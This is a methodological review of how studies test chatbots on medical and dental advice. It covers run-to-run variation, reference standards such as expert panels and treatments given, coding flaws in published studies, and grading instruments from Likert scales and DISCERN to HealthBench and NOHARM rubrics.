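In *Insufficient Transparency in Stochasticity Reporting in Large Language Model Studies*, Suh, Yi and colleagues (2024) found that 134 of 159 health-care LLM studies (84.3%) did not report the number of query attempts. Their sample covers only papers published between 30 November 2022 and 25 June 2024 in journals in the top tenth of their field by impact factor. They suspect that reporting is worse in other journals. Ko and colleagues give the same figure, but they took it from this paper and used the same 159 studies, so it is not independent confirmation.

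Of the 23 studies that repeated their queries and explained how they used the results, 17 analysed a single attempt, such as the first. Three averaged the attempts, two counted a case as correct if any attempt was right, and one took a majority vote. In the worked example, counting a case as correct if any attempt was right would raise the result from 95% to 99.4%.

*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and Ueda, 2026) found that radiology studies still often left out the model version and the access date, though reporting may have improved since 2024.

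### The same questions on different dates

In *Examination of the reliability and readability*, Kilinç and Mansiz (2024) put patients' questions about orthodontics to ChatGPT on 20 April 2023 and again, after an update, on 12 July. The average score on DISCERN, a scale for the reliability of written health information, rose from 2.38 to 2.82 for questions about treatment and barely changed for general questions (2.96 to 3.04). They conclude that the text became harder to read, because the Flesch reading-ease score fell. However, the school grade needed to understand the text also fell slightly, which suggests it became easier to read.

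A change between two dates can come from an update or from ordinary variation between runs. The abstract mentions no repeated runs on either date, so the two are hard to separate here. *Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots* (İlgenli, Avcı and Köse, 2026) used a better design, in which five chat systems answered 26 endodontic questions on three days in July 2025, a week apart, with three separate sessions each day. Differences between sessions on the same day were just significant (p = 0.048), and differences between days were just short of significance (p = 0.054). These p-values are practically equal, so variation within a single day can be about as easy to detect as variation over two weeks.

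The systems also differed in how consistent their answers were over time. In *Are answers obtained from artificial intelligence models for information purposes repeatable?* (Tunca, Kaplan and Tunca, 2026), four systems answered 40 orthodontic questions on days 0, 7 and 14. Repeatability ranged from an ICC of 0.67 for Gemini to 0.96 for ChatGPT-3.5, the oldest OpenAI model in the test. The abstract also reports correlations of only 0.28 to 0.38 between dates, which are hard to reconcile with ICCs that high.

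*Performance comparison of large language models in treatment planning* tests something closer to management advice. Five systems, including ChatGPT 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, planned the restoration of root-filled teeth in 25 cases over three weeks, and blinded evaluators scored the plans with a 39-item checklist. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became significantly more accurate over time, and no system gave perfectly repeatable results. Gemini and Claude gave more complete plans after seeing examples of expert answers, so a system's score can depend on what the researchers showed it earlier.

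### When the model is replaced before the paper appears

Seo and colleagues finished their queries in December 2024, about a year and a half before their paper came out. A critic could reasonably ask why the score of a system that few people still use matters. Smyth and Tsichlaki faced the same problem when OpenAI released ChatGPT-5.2 after they had collected their data. They accept that their findings do not carry over to newer versions, but argue that patients were using the older systems at the time and that the patterns they found can guide tests of later systems.

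Test cases can remain useful after a model's scores are out of date. If a team freezes the vignettes, prompts, reference answers and scoring rules, anyone can rerun the test on a new model. Yin's extraction test needs only 120 prompts for one pass, and software can score most of it because each answer contains a yes-or-no decision. A rerun would quickly show whether a current model still recommends extraction for every patient. Shared cases would also make results easier to combine. Matos and colleagues could not pool the orthodontic studies in their review because the systems, prompts and scoring methods differed too much.

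Rerunning is slower when people have to grade the answers, as two endodontists did for the 1,170 replies in the study by İlgenli and colleagues. New raters may also be stricter than the old ones, which would look like a change in the model. To avoid this, a team can keep the original answers and have raters grade old and new ones together without knowing which is which. It can also include an open model that it runs on its own computers and never updates. If that model's score changes by more than its usual variation between runs, something in the test has changed.

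## What counts as the right answer

Keeping the reference answers fixed makes a test repeatable, but it does not ensure that the answers are right. For management advice, a team can take the reference answers from a guideline or systematic review, a panel of experts, the treatment the patient received, or the patient's outcome. Advice that is right by one of these standards can be wrong by another.

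*Management of Dupuytren's Disease* (2025) describes an invented patient, a 61-year-old IT worker with untreated Dupuytren's disease, in which cords of thickened tissue in the palm pull the fingers down. His ring finger is bent 35 degrees at the knuckle and 50 degrees at the middle joint. A surgeon can divide the cord through the skin with a needle (needle aponeurotomy), inject an enzyme that weakens it (collagenase), or cut it out in an open operation (fasciectomy). Of three hand surgeons, each with more than 20 years of experience, one chose the needle and two chose fasciectomy.

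### Four standards

A guideline works well as a standard where the evidence is strong. If a chat system says wisdom teeth crowd the front teeth, published research is enough to mark it wrong. A guideline helps less for the man with the bent finger. Huisstede (2013) reports a European consensus guideline on Dupuytren's disease that lists factors relevant to choosing a surgical technique, such as age, earlier surgery in the same area and the surgeon's experience. A list like this can show that an answer ignored something important, but it rarely singles out one treatment. Guidelines also go out of date, and they may include treatments a clinic cannot offer. ChatGPT proposed collagenase in nine of the study's 22 cases, while the surgeons mentioned it in one, and only "if available".

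An expert panel can judge the individual case, but its verdict depends on who is on the panel. *AI in orthodontic treatment planning*, a review of 19 studies, warns that using expert opinion as the standard may have inflated their reported accuracy. A program that has learned the habits of a group of experts will score well against that group, whether or not those habits are good.

The treatment given reflects a decision made with the patient in the room, but it may have been only one of several good choices, and the file may not include the reasons for it. *Orthognathic vs. Orthodontic Treatment* (Bianchi, 2025) shows how much the score depends on the standard used. Two orthodontists and two surgeons received 32 X-ray measurements for each of 920 patients and decided whether the patient needed jaw surgery or orthodontic treatment alone. Their accuracy ranged from 45% to 70% when measured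 against the treatment the patients had received, while the best two reached 86.4% when measured against the panel's own consensus.

The rise looks more like an effect of changing the standard than a benefit of deciding together, which is how Bianchi interprets it. Each clinician's vote presumably counted towards the consensus, which automatically raises agreement. The low scores against the actual treatment don't prove poor judgement, since the four clinicians could not see the patients' faces or ask whether they wanted an operation.

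Outcomes are closest to what patients care about, but each patient gets only one treatment, so researchers can learn how the alternative would have turned out only by comparing groups. *Comparative Outcomes of Dupuytren Disease Treatment* (Binhammer, 2018) concludes from such comparisons that the results of collagenase and the needle do not differ significantly after one to two years. A panel that preferred the needle and marked collagenase wrong would therefore be rejecting a treatment that works about as well, although one trial found more complications with collagenase.

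The three surgeons disagreed on whether to use the needle or fasciectomy, and the evidence on that choice was weaker. *A feasibility study investigating the acceptability and design*, the protocol for a preliminary trial of the two treatments, says that the decision rests mainly on what the surgeon and the patient prefer, because good trials are lacking. It also says that specialists had not agreed on which questionnaire should measure the patient's result.

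### How much clinicians differ on the same case

McMillan, Yeung and Binhammer (2017), in *Variation in Treatment Recommendations for Dupuytren Disease*, gave 36 hand surgeons from nine countries the same 16 descriptions of a bent ring finger, which differed only in the patient's age, the thickness of the cord, the joints involved and the degree of bending. On average, two surgeons recommended the same treatment 26% of the time. The agreement coefficient was 0.012, practically chance level, and the surgeons did not all agree on any case.

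The surgeons ticked more than one treatment as equally appropriate in 36% of their answers. Some of the variation in their recommendations came from cost and access. European surgeons recommended collagenase 9% of the time and North American surgeons 39%, and many surgeons worked where patients had to pay for it. In their comments, the surgeons most often said the choice depended on what the patient wanted.

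Training matters too. Doermann, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Distal Radius Fracture Management*, showed 50 orthopaedic surgeons the same 30 wrist fractures. The 25 with a hand-surgery certificate chose to operate in 90% of their decisions, and the other 25 in 66%. The surgeon's own characteristics accounted for 17% of the variation that the statistical model attributed to its factors, as much as the patient's occupation did. A panel of certified hand surgeons would thus mark many non-surgical answers wrong that other orthopaedic surgeons would have given themselves. (Half of the fractures were of a type that often needs surgery, so neither rate applies to ordinary clinics.)

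Orthodontists seem to agree more often on whether to extract teeth. Baumrind, Korn and colleagues (1996), in *The decision to extract*, had five clinicians at one university judge 148 patients independently. All five favoured extraction for 59 patients, all five opposed it for 38, and they split over the other 51. On average, two of the clinicians agreed on between 79% and 86% of the patients, depending on how the splits fell. A chat system that agreed with an orthodontist on about 80% of such patients would be doing about as well as a colleague. GPT-4o's 47.5% in Yin's extraction test is far below that, even allowing for the different mix of patients.

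The accepted answer also changes over time. In *Which factors influence orthodontists in their decision to extract?* (Evrard, Tepedino and colleagues, 2019), 28 Belgian orthodontists planned treatment for 14 patients with moderate crowding. Those with more than 15 years in practice would extract teeth in 24% of cases, but said they would have done so in 39% at the start of their careers. Such recollections are imperfect, but old patient records could well contain extractions that the same orthodontists would now avoid, and a study that used those records as the standard would score outdated advice as correct.

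Clinicians agree more often when the question is narrow. In *Consensus on orthodontic treatment eligibility in Finnish health care system*, pairs of orthodontists decided whether patients qualified for publicly funded treatment and agreed on 145 of 166 (87%).

### Matching any surgeon

The team behind *Management of Dupuytren's Disease* wrote 22 cases and put them to five chat systems in January 2025. The three surgeons answered separately, and they agreed little more than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa 0.122). The paper scores the systems in two ways:

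| System | Matched at least one surgeon | Matched a given surgeon, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 86.4% | 45.5% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.8% | 42.4% |
| Perplexity | 77.3% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63.6% | 33.4% |
| Copilot | 40.9% | 27.3% |

The first column is an overlap score. A case counts as correct if the system names at least one treatment that at least one surgeon also named. This test is easy to pass because there are three surgeons to match and the system may name several treatments.

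Suppose there are six possible treatments, at least one surgeon has chosen each of three of them, and an answer counts as right if it includes any of those three. A program could score 80% without any medical knowledge by naming two different treatments at random, because only 3 of the 15 possible pairs contain no treatment that a surgeon chose.

| Treatments named at random | Overlap score | Precision | Recall | Jaccard index |
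|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 67% | 42% |

The other columns are averages of three stricter measures. Precision is the share of the system's options that are also in the reference set. Recall is the share of the reference set that the system named. The Jaccard index is the number of options the two sets share divided by the number of distinct options in the two sets combined, so both superfluous and missing options lower it. Precision is the best of these measures for detecting guesswork, because it stays at 50% however many options the program names. Recall and the Jaccard index still rise with longer answers, though neither comes near 100% here.

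All these measures depend on how the team sorts treatments into categories. For the IT worker, ChatGPT suggested collagenase or needle treatment first, then limited fasciectomy if the correction was inadequate. The surgeons named needle treatment and fasciectomy. The team gave "limited fasciectomy" and "partial fasciectomy" separate codes, although surgeons commonly use both names for the same operation. It coded ChatGPT's fasciectomy as limited and the surgeons' as partial.

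| | As the study coded it | With one code for both |
|---|---|---|
| Options in common | 1 | 2 |
| Precision | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Recall | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Jaccard index | 1 of 4 | 2 of 3 |

Across all 22 cases, using one code raises Gemini's average match with a given surgeon from 48% to 67%. (The 48% comes from the published codes, and the paper prints 45.5%.)

The codes also undermine the paper's main conclusion, that the systems did better where the surgeons were unanimous. The paper reports 90.0% for ChatGPT and 92.0% for Gemini in those cases. According to the codes, all three surgeons had an option in common in only four cases, of which ChatGPT matched two and Gemini three. Each system matched at least one surgeon in 16 of the other 18 cases. We would expect this from an overlap score, because more answers count as correct when the surgeons disagree more.

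The ranking of the systems is also unreliable. Gemini's lead over ChatGPT comes from one case, a man of 72 with a slightly bent finger. Both systems advised monitoring him and considering needle treatment or collagenase if he got worse. But the team coded ChatGPT's answer as conservative treatment, which no surgeon had chosen, and Gemini's as needle treatment or collagenase, which matched all three surgeons' choices.

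For eight consecutive cases, the team gave DeepSeek's answers the same codes as Copilot's, and those codes contradict what DeepSeek wrote. For example, the team coded DeepSeek's advice to remove the cord and overlying skin as conservative treatment. If scored on what it wrote, DeepSeek would match at least one surgeon in about 18 of the 22 cases, the same as ChatGPT. Nine of Copilot's answers describe the next patient on the list instead of the patient in question.

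Several of the printed percentages are impossible with 22 cases. For example, the paper reports that ChatGPT and Gemini had an option in common in 75.0% of cases, which would be 16.5 cases. The published codes show that they shared an option in 21 cases.

### Credit for "if unstable"

Conditional answers cause a similar problem in *Breaking Bones, Breaking Barriers* (Marcaccini, Seth and colleagues, 2025). The study gave details of 58 real hand fractures to ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 and compared their advice with the operation each patient had. It split every plan into coded steps, such as open reduction (setting the bone through a cut), wires, plates and splints. ChatGPT scored 98.3% for accuracy and 58.5% for precision. Accuracy was 63.8% for DeepSeek and 19.0% for Gemini.

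ChatGPT's plan was counted as accurate if at least one of its steps was also part of the operation, which was true in 57 of the 58 cases. Its whole plan matched the surgeon's in only 18 cases (31%).

One patient, a 72-year-old man, had a fingertip bone broken by a cricket ball. ChatGPT advised a wire if the fracture was unstable and a splint otherwise. The team coded this as wire plus splint, and because the surgeon had used a wire, ChatGPT's answer counted as correct. It would also have counted as correct if the surgeon had used a splint. ChatGPT did not say whether this fracture was unstable, which was what the surgeon had to decide.

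Gemini also gave a conditional answer for the same man, advising a splint, with surgical repair to be considered if the bone was significantly displaced. The team coded this as splint plus open reduction and counted it as wrong. In the published table, 48 of ChatGPT's 58 answers contain the word "if". The table's case summaries seldom mention whether the bone was displaced or unstable, so the systems may not have had enough information to give an unconditional answer.

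The accuracy measure is so lenient that a program could score 100%, and beat ChatGPT, by recommending the same three steps for every patient: open reduction, wires, and the GAMP technique, a method of stabilising fractures that these surgeons often used. At least one of the three was part of every operation. The program's precision would be lower than ChatGPT's, at 42% against 62% when both are calculated from the published codes.

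The categories also affected DeepSeek's score. The model often recommended pinning the bone through the skin, which surgeons usually do with wires, but pinning and wire fixation had separate codes. Counting pinning as wire fixation would add six matches.

All 58 patients had surgery, so the study cannot show whether a model recommends unnecessary operations. The sample also put Gemini at a disadvantage, because Gemini usually suggested a splint first. That approach would have suited most patients in Atkinson and Cuomo's clinic, where the consultant rarely operated.

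### Standards that allow more than one right answer

Researchers could avoid much of this by asking experts to judge every option instead of picking one. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues did this in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) for 100 cases based on real written consultations between primary-care doctors and specialists. They had eight language models propose both good and bad actions for each case, and physicians merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 options. Three physicians then independently rated each option on the RAND/UCLA scale, an established method for judging whether a treatment's expected benefit outweighs its expected harm. A rating of 7 to 9 means the doctor should take the action, 4 to 6 means its value is uncertain, and 1 to 3 means the doctor should not take it.

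The raters could also mark options as equivalent, such as two suitable antibiotics. Leaving out an appropriate action and recommending an inappropriate one both count as errors, weighted by the possible harm. Including or leaving out an uncertain option does not affect the score.

For the IT worker, three surgeons might give these invented ratings:

| Option | Ratings | Median | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
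| Needle | 7, 7, 8 | 7 | Appropriate |
| Fasciectomy | 7, 8, 8 | 8 | Appropriate |
| Collagenase | 4, 6, 7 | 6 | Uncertain |
| Observation only | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | Inappropriate |
| Amputation | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Inappropriate |

If the raters mark needle fasciotomy and fasciectomy as alternatives, a system that recommends either gets full credit. It loses credit if it also suggests amputation, but not if it also suggests collagenase.

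Experts probably agree more on such ratings than on a single best treatment, because a surgeon who prefers needle treatment may still consider fasciectomy reasonable. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement on appropriate and inappropriate options, but their definition of agreement is lenient. Ratings count as agreeing if they are within two points of each other, so 6, 7 and 8 agree even though 6 means "uncertain". The figure can't be compared with the kappa of 0.122 for the Dupuytren surgeons. The method also takes a lot of work, with 12,747 ratings for the 100 cases. A hand-surgery team could manage with only 396, if three surgeons rated six options for each of 22 Dupuytren cases.

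#### One first choice

Ratings alone still reward a system for listing every reasonable treatment, so the prompt should also ask which one the system would recommend first. Alternatives can go in a separate answer, scored separately. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan addressed this in the grading for their study of aligners and braces. If a chatbot mentioned the need for an examination but clearly leaned towards one appliance, the coders recorded the appliance and noted the examination separately.

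When the right treatment depends on a particular fact, the vignette should include that fact. An answer such as "a wire if unstable, a splint otherwise" then becomes a definite recommendation, because the reader knows whether the fracture is stable. If the vignette deliberately omits the fact, the right answer may be that nobody can decide yet, and the reference standard needs a category for that. The aligner study had one, separate from its category for cases that suited both aligners and braces. The Swiss survey of ChatGPT-4o had no answer key, so it avoided these decisions.

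#### Surgeons as the yardstick

A score against a panel means little until one knows how a surgeon would do against the same panel. To find out, a team can take one surgeon out of the panel, score that surgeon against the others, and repeat this for each member. The system has to face the same reduced panels, because a larger panel is easier to match. Applied to the published Dupuytren codes, with the overlap score, this gives:

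| Reference | Remaining surgeon matched | Gemini matched |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons 2 and 3 | 12 of 22 | 12 of 22 |
| Surgeons 1 and 3 | 17 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Surgeons 1 and 2 | 11 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Average | 61% | 73% |

Gemini seems to agree with surgeons more than they agree with one another because it named about two options per case, while the surgeons usually named one. If one option were picked at random from those each had named, Gemini would match a surgeon 44% of the time on average, and the surgeons would match one another 55% of the time. Using one code for the two kinds of fasciectomy raises these figures to 51% and 66%.

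With 22 cases and three surgeons, either gap could be due to chance. Gemini's actual first choices might also do better than random picks from its list, but the team did not ask for them.

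## Scales and rubrics for grading answers

After deciding which advice counts as correct, a team needs a way to grade free-text answers. Several of the instruments in use were designed for leaflets, websites or technical manuals, and some of these can grade a dangerous answer above a safe one.

Take an invented case. A 24-year-old rugby player writes that he grabbed an opponent's shirt three days ago and felt a pop in his ring finger. It is swollen, and he cannot bend the tip. The tendon that bends the fingertip has probably torn off the bone, and after a week or two a surgeon may no longer be able to reattach it. One system gives a fluent answer with a serious mistake:

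> This sounds like a sprain, which is very common in rugby. Tape the finger to the one beside it to support the joint while it heals. Too much rest can make it stiff, so start bending it gently after ten days. A splint gives more support but is harder to play in. Most sprains heal within six weeks. If the tip still will not bend by then, see your doctor.

Another gives a short, correct answer:

> You may have torn the tendon that bends the fingertip. You should see a hand surgeon within two days. You will probably need an operation to reattach it, and in a week or two that may no longer be possible.

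### Scales that depend on the rater noticing

On a five-point agreement scale, also called a Likert scale, raters read a statement such as "The advice is correct" and choose a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Psychologists developed these scales to measure attitudes, and a score records only how much the rater agrees with the statement. A low score can reflect a dangerous error if the statement is about correctness and the rater notices the error. A fluent answer with the same error would still get a 5 for "The answer is clear." Averages can also hide errors that raters noticed. Nine answers rated 5 and one rated 1 average 4.6, which is higher than the average of ten answers rated 4.

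Several dental studies give marks out of 10 for closeness to a model answer. In *Evaluating the evidence-based potential of six large language models in paediatric dentistry* (Dermata, Arhakis and colleagues, 2025), two specialists marked replies to ten questions this way. ChatGPT-4 averaged 8.08, Gemini Advanced 8.06 and Copilot 5.41. ChatGPT-4 did not differ significantly from three of the other five models in the study's own tests, although the abstract describes it as significantly better than all of them. Readers also can't tell from a mark of 8 whether the answer lost two points over a detail or over a warning the patient needed.

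Chatzopoulos, Koidou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Answering Clinical Questions*, marked answers for comprehensiveness, scientific accuracy, clarity and relevance. If a surgeon gave the fluent answer 5 for comprehensiveness, 1 for accuracy, 10 for clarity and 8 for relevance, it would average 6.0. That is higher than Copilot's average of 5.68 in their study of gum disease around the roots of molars, so high marks for clarity and relevance can make up for a very low mark for accuracy.

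The Global Quality Score (GQS) is an overall rating from 1 to 5. Bernard and colleagues drew it up in 2007 to rate websites about inflammatory bowel disease, and their wording covers flow, missing information and usefulness to patients, but not accuracy. *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education* (Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan, 2026) used a version that does cover accuracy, in which a 1 includes inaccurate or misleading answers and a 5 requires reliable, safety-conscious advice. If a study reports a GQS without its wording, readers can't be sure what the score means.

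Even with the stricter wording, the average score was a poor guide to safety. On 1 May 2026 the study tested four chat products with 40 questions about eating and drinking during orthodontic treatment. The free version of Gemini averaged 4.0, which is "good", but two of its 40 answers were potentially harmful. The free version of ChatGPT averaged 3.8 with three harmful answers, Gemini Pro 4.1 with one, and ChatGPT Plus 4.9 with none. All four products had a median of 100% on a separate scale for understandability.

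QUEST, the scheme that Gorgos and colleagues used for hand-surgery answers, lists 17 qualities to rate, ranging from accuracy and empathy to bias and trust, but has no total score of its own. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) derived it from 142 studies in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*. One sample yes-or-no question is whether the answer contains potentially harmful information, and a surgeon would answer yes for the fluent answer. A harm rating has little effect when a team averages it with the rest. If all 17 qualities were rated from 1 to 5, giving the worst harm rating instead of the best would lower the average by only 0.24. Teams can also leave harm out. *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3*, a study of weight-loss surgery, acknowledges that its accuracy ratings covered safety only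 indirectly.

### DISCERN and readability formulas

DISCERN is a questionnaire from the 1990s that helps people without specialist knowledge judge leaflets about treatment choices. It has 16 questions, each rated from 1 to 5. Eight cover the leaflet's reliability (such as whether it names its sources), seven cover how it describes treatments, and the last is an overall rating. According to the University of Oxford's *DISCERN* page, the questionnaire cannot assess scientific accuracy, because that would require checking other sources. Studies of chat systems sometimes overlook this. *Large language models and child mortality*, for instance, presents its DISCERN results under the heading "Reliability and accuracy".

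On the seven treatment questions, the fluent answer does well because it explains how the tape works, mentions a drawback and offers an alternative. The short answer gets full marks only on the question about what happens without treatment. The other questions also suit leaflets better than chat replies. For example, a reply that doesn't list its sources loses points even if everything in it is right.

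The modified DISCERN, which Singh and colleagues made in 2012 to rate YouTube videos on rheumatoid arthritis, has five yes-or-no questions, with one point for each "yes". They cover clear aims, reliable sources, balance, further references and areas of uncertainty, but not whether the advice is correct.

Readability formulas do not involve the meaning of the text at all. Kincaid and colleagues developed the Flesch–Kincaid grade in 1975 for US Navy training material, to estimate the American school grade a reader needs:

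grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The short, correct answer has 38 words, 3 sentences and 53 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 12.67 + 11.8 × 1.39 − 15.59, or about 5.8. The fluent answer has 73 words, 6 sentences and 85 syllables, and its grade is 2.9. Words such as "operation" and "fingertip" make the correct answer look harder to read. Changing "two days" to "two months" in the correct answer would not change its grade.

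The older Flesch reading-ease score uses the same two ratios, but a higher score means easier text, and it gives word length, relative to sentence length, nearly three times the weight that the other formula does. The two formulas can therefore disagree when sentences get shorter and words get longer. That would explain why, in Kilinç and Mansiz's comparison of ChatGPT before and after an update, the text became harder by one measure and easier by the other.

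The table shows how a hand surgeon who notices the mistake might score the pair. Only the last row follows from a formula.

| Instrument | Fluent, wrong | Short, correct | Can it register the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with "the answer is clear" (1–5) | 5 | 4 | No |
| Agreement with "the advice is correct" (1–5) | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Marks out of 10, average of four qualities | 6.0 | 8.25 | Partly |
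| GQS with wording on accuracy (1–5) | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| QUEST question on harm | Harmful | Not harmful | Yes |
| DISCERN, seven treatment questions (7–35) | 25 | 13 | No |
| Modified DISCERN (0–5) | 2 | 2 | No |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade (lower is easier) | 2.9 | 5.8 | No |

A rater who missed the mistake would probably prefer the fluent answer on nearly every row.

### Rubrics with separate criteria

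A rubric reduces this dependence on the rater by spelling out in advance what to look for. Specialists write a list of criteria for each case, and a grader decides whether the answer meets each one. Meeting a criterion adds points if it describes something the answer should contain and subtracts points if it describes something harmful. The score is the total divided by the highest possible total.

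The best-known example is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote the grading criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and GPT-4.1 decides which ones an answer meets. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) count 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that average scores doubled within a year but worst-case performance was about a third lower.

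HealthBench scores depend on the grader as well as on the answers. When *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with another model as the grader, scores on one part of the test fell by 6.4 points. Physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the decisions about the criteria in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026).

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own requests, such as consultations, documentation and research. It consists of 525 cases chosen from 15,079 conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports these scores out of 100:

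| Answers by | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

OpenAI built the test and came first on it, but has published the cases so that others can check. The selection favours hard cases, and about a third come from physicians trying to find weaknesses in the models, so the scores do not estimate everyday quality. *MDIA* (2026) identifies a fault in OpenAI's reference code, which submits only the user's last message, although 115 of the 525 cases contain a second message that refines the question.

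The physicians' score of 43.7 does not mean that more than half of their advice was bad, because doctors rarely put everything relevant into one reply. In *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test with 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 cases, physicians answered 285 cases and met only 34% of the criteria that other physicians had written. Long answers tend to meet more criteria, so HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes.

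Zheng and colleagues gave no credit to answers that met fewer than ten criteria, to avoid rewarding scattered correct points. Each criterion from the tenth on adds 1/21 of the full score. As a result, the formula can favour an erratic system over a consistent one. A system that meets 15 criteria in each of two cases averages 29%, while one that meets 5 in the first case and 25 in the second averages 38%, although it would give the first patient very poor advice.

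#### Errors that rubrics miss

A rubric can only penalise errors that its criteria cover. To test how often this matters, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, had another model insert a single medical error into each of a set of answers by OpenAI's o3, then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs, and about 80% of their verdicts were that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

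Both versions most often received the same score. Counting ties as half, the HealthBench rubrics scored the original answer higher 60% of the time, when chance would be 50%. The rate for HealthBench Professional was close to 50%, probably because it has only about two criteria per case. Wrong doses and wrong cut-off values were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the reviewing clinicians strongly agreed that these errors matter.

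Farrow and colleagues inserted the errors, so the results do not show how often real answers contain errors that a rubric would miss. They do suggest how to write better criteria. Criteria specific to a question caught more errors than generic ones, but only if they named the fact that the error changed. Checking each claim against a web search caught many of the missed errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers.

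### Two sample rubrics

For the rugby player, a rubric could look like this:

| The answer includes | Points | Fluent, wrong | Short, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A torn tendon as the likely injury | +7 | 0 | 7 |
| A visit to a hand surgeon or emergency department within four days | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| A warning that delay can make repair impossible | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| An operation as the probable treatment | +4 | 0 | 4 |
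| No sport until a surgeon has examined the finger | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| An X-ray to look for a torn-off piece of bone | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting more than a week before seeing a doctor | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| A sprain as the diagnosis, with no mention of a tendon | −7 | −7 | 0 |
| Bending exercises before anyone has examined the finger | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| **Score (maximum 30 points)** | | **−67%** | **87%** |

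If the short answer recommended seeing a surgeon within two months, missing the four-day deadline, its score would fall from 87% to 20%. If the second criterion required only "a visit to a hand surgeon" and there were no penalty for waiting, the score would stay at 87%. A team can find such gaps before the study by inserting errors into good answers and checking whether the score drops.

In the orthodontic case, a 15-year-old girl with 3 mm of crowding in each arch, upright front teeth and a balanced profile asks how to get straighter teeth. Orthodontists would normally keep all her teeth but could make room in more than one way, so one criterion accepts either of two methods.

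| The answer includes | Points |
|---|---|
| A first choice that keeps all the permanent teeth | +10 |
| Widening the arch or filing enamel between the teeth (either is enough) | +5 |
| No treatment as a reasonable option if the crowding doesn't bother her | +4 |
| An examination and X-rays before treatment starts | +3 |
| A retainer afterwards, because teeth tend to drift back | +3 |
| Removal of premolars as the first choice | −10 |
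| A claim that the crowding will damage her health if she leaves it | −4 |

An answer that recommends removing premolars but covers the examination, the retainer and the option of no treatment scores 0 out of 25. Without the penalty it would score 40% despite the wrong advice. Similarly, GPT-4o's reasoning about extractions improved while its advice stayed wrong. Both rubrics are illustrations, and a panel would have to approve their criteria and points before a study used them.

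### Grading harm

An answer with a dangerous error can still get a high rubric total by earning many minor points, so teams should grade harm separately. Raters need to judge how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. Likelihood depends on whether anyone acts on the advice and whether harm follows if they do. The rugby player can follow the advice to wait without anyone's help, but the girl has some protection because a dentist would have to agree to remove her premolars. That protection is weaker if a dentist is the one asking the chat system.

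Wrong advice and missing advice can both cause harm. The fluent answer contains both, because it recommends waiting and does not mention the surgeon, so one misdiagnosis could count as two severe errors. A team can avoid this distortion by also reporting the share of cases with at least one severe error.

NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, has physicians rate treatment options from 1 to 9 and uses those ratings to grade the severity of errors. Leaving out an option rated 9 is a severe error, one rated 8 a moderate error and one rated 7 a mild error. Recommending an option rated 1 is a severe error, one rated 2 a moderate error and one rated 3 a mild error. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

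Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case requires four actions, and omitting one would be a severe error, omitting another a moderate error, and omitting either of the other two a mild error, for a total weight of 34. A system that recommends only the first action gets 24/34, or 71%, of the credit for covering what was needed. A system that recommends only the other three gets 29%. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they gave a stable ranking of the systems, so the weights do not mean that clinicians consider one severe error as bad as 24 mild ones.

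The study tested 20 language models and four clinical search tools, which look up medical literature before answering, mostly in May and June 2026. Depending on the system, answers contained an error with potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical search tools had the lowest error rates. Doing nothing would have had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's. Missing advice accounted for over 80% of the severe errors.

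That last figure probably overstates how often the systems overlooked something. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many of the missing actions were counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. The ratings also describe potential harm, with no estimate of how likely a patient is to suffer it.

Other measurements use different definitions, so their rates are not comparable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a test by Draelos and colleagues in which four models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patients' questions. *IatroBench* (2026) separately scores harm from missing advice, from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in many scenarios, but in one it scored the maximum of 4, while four of the other five models scored 1. An average over all scenarios would hide such a failure.

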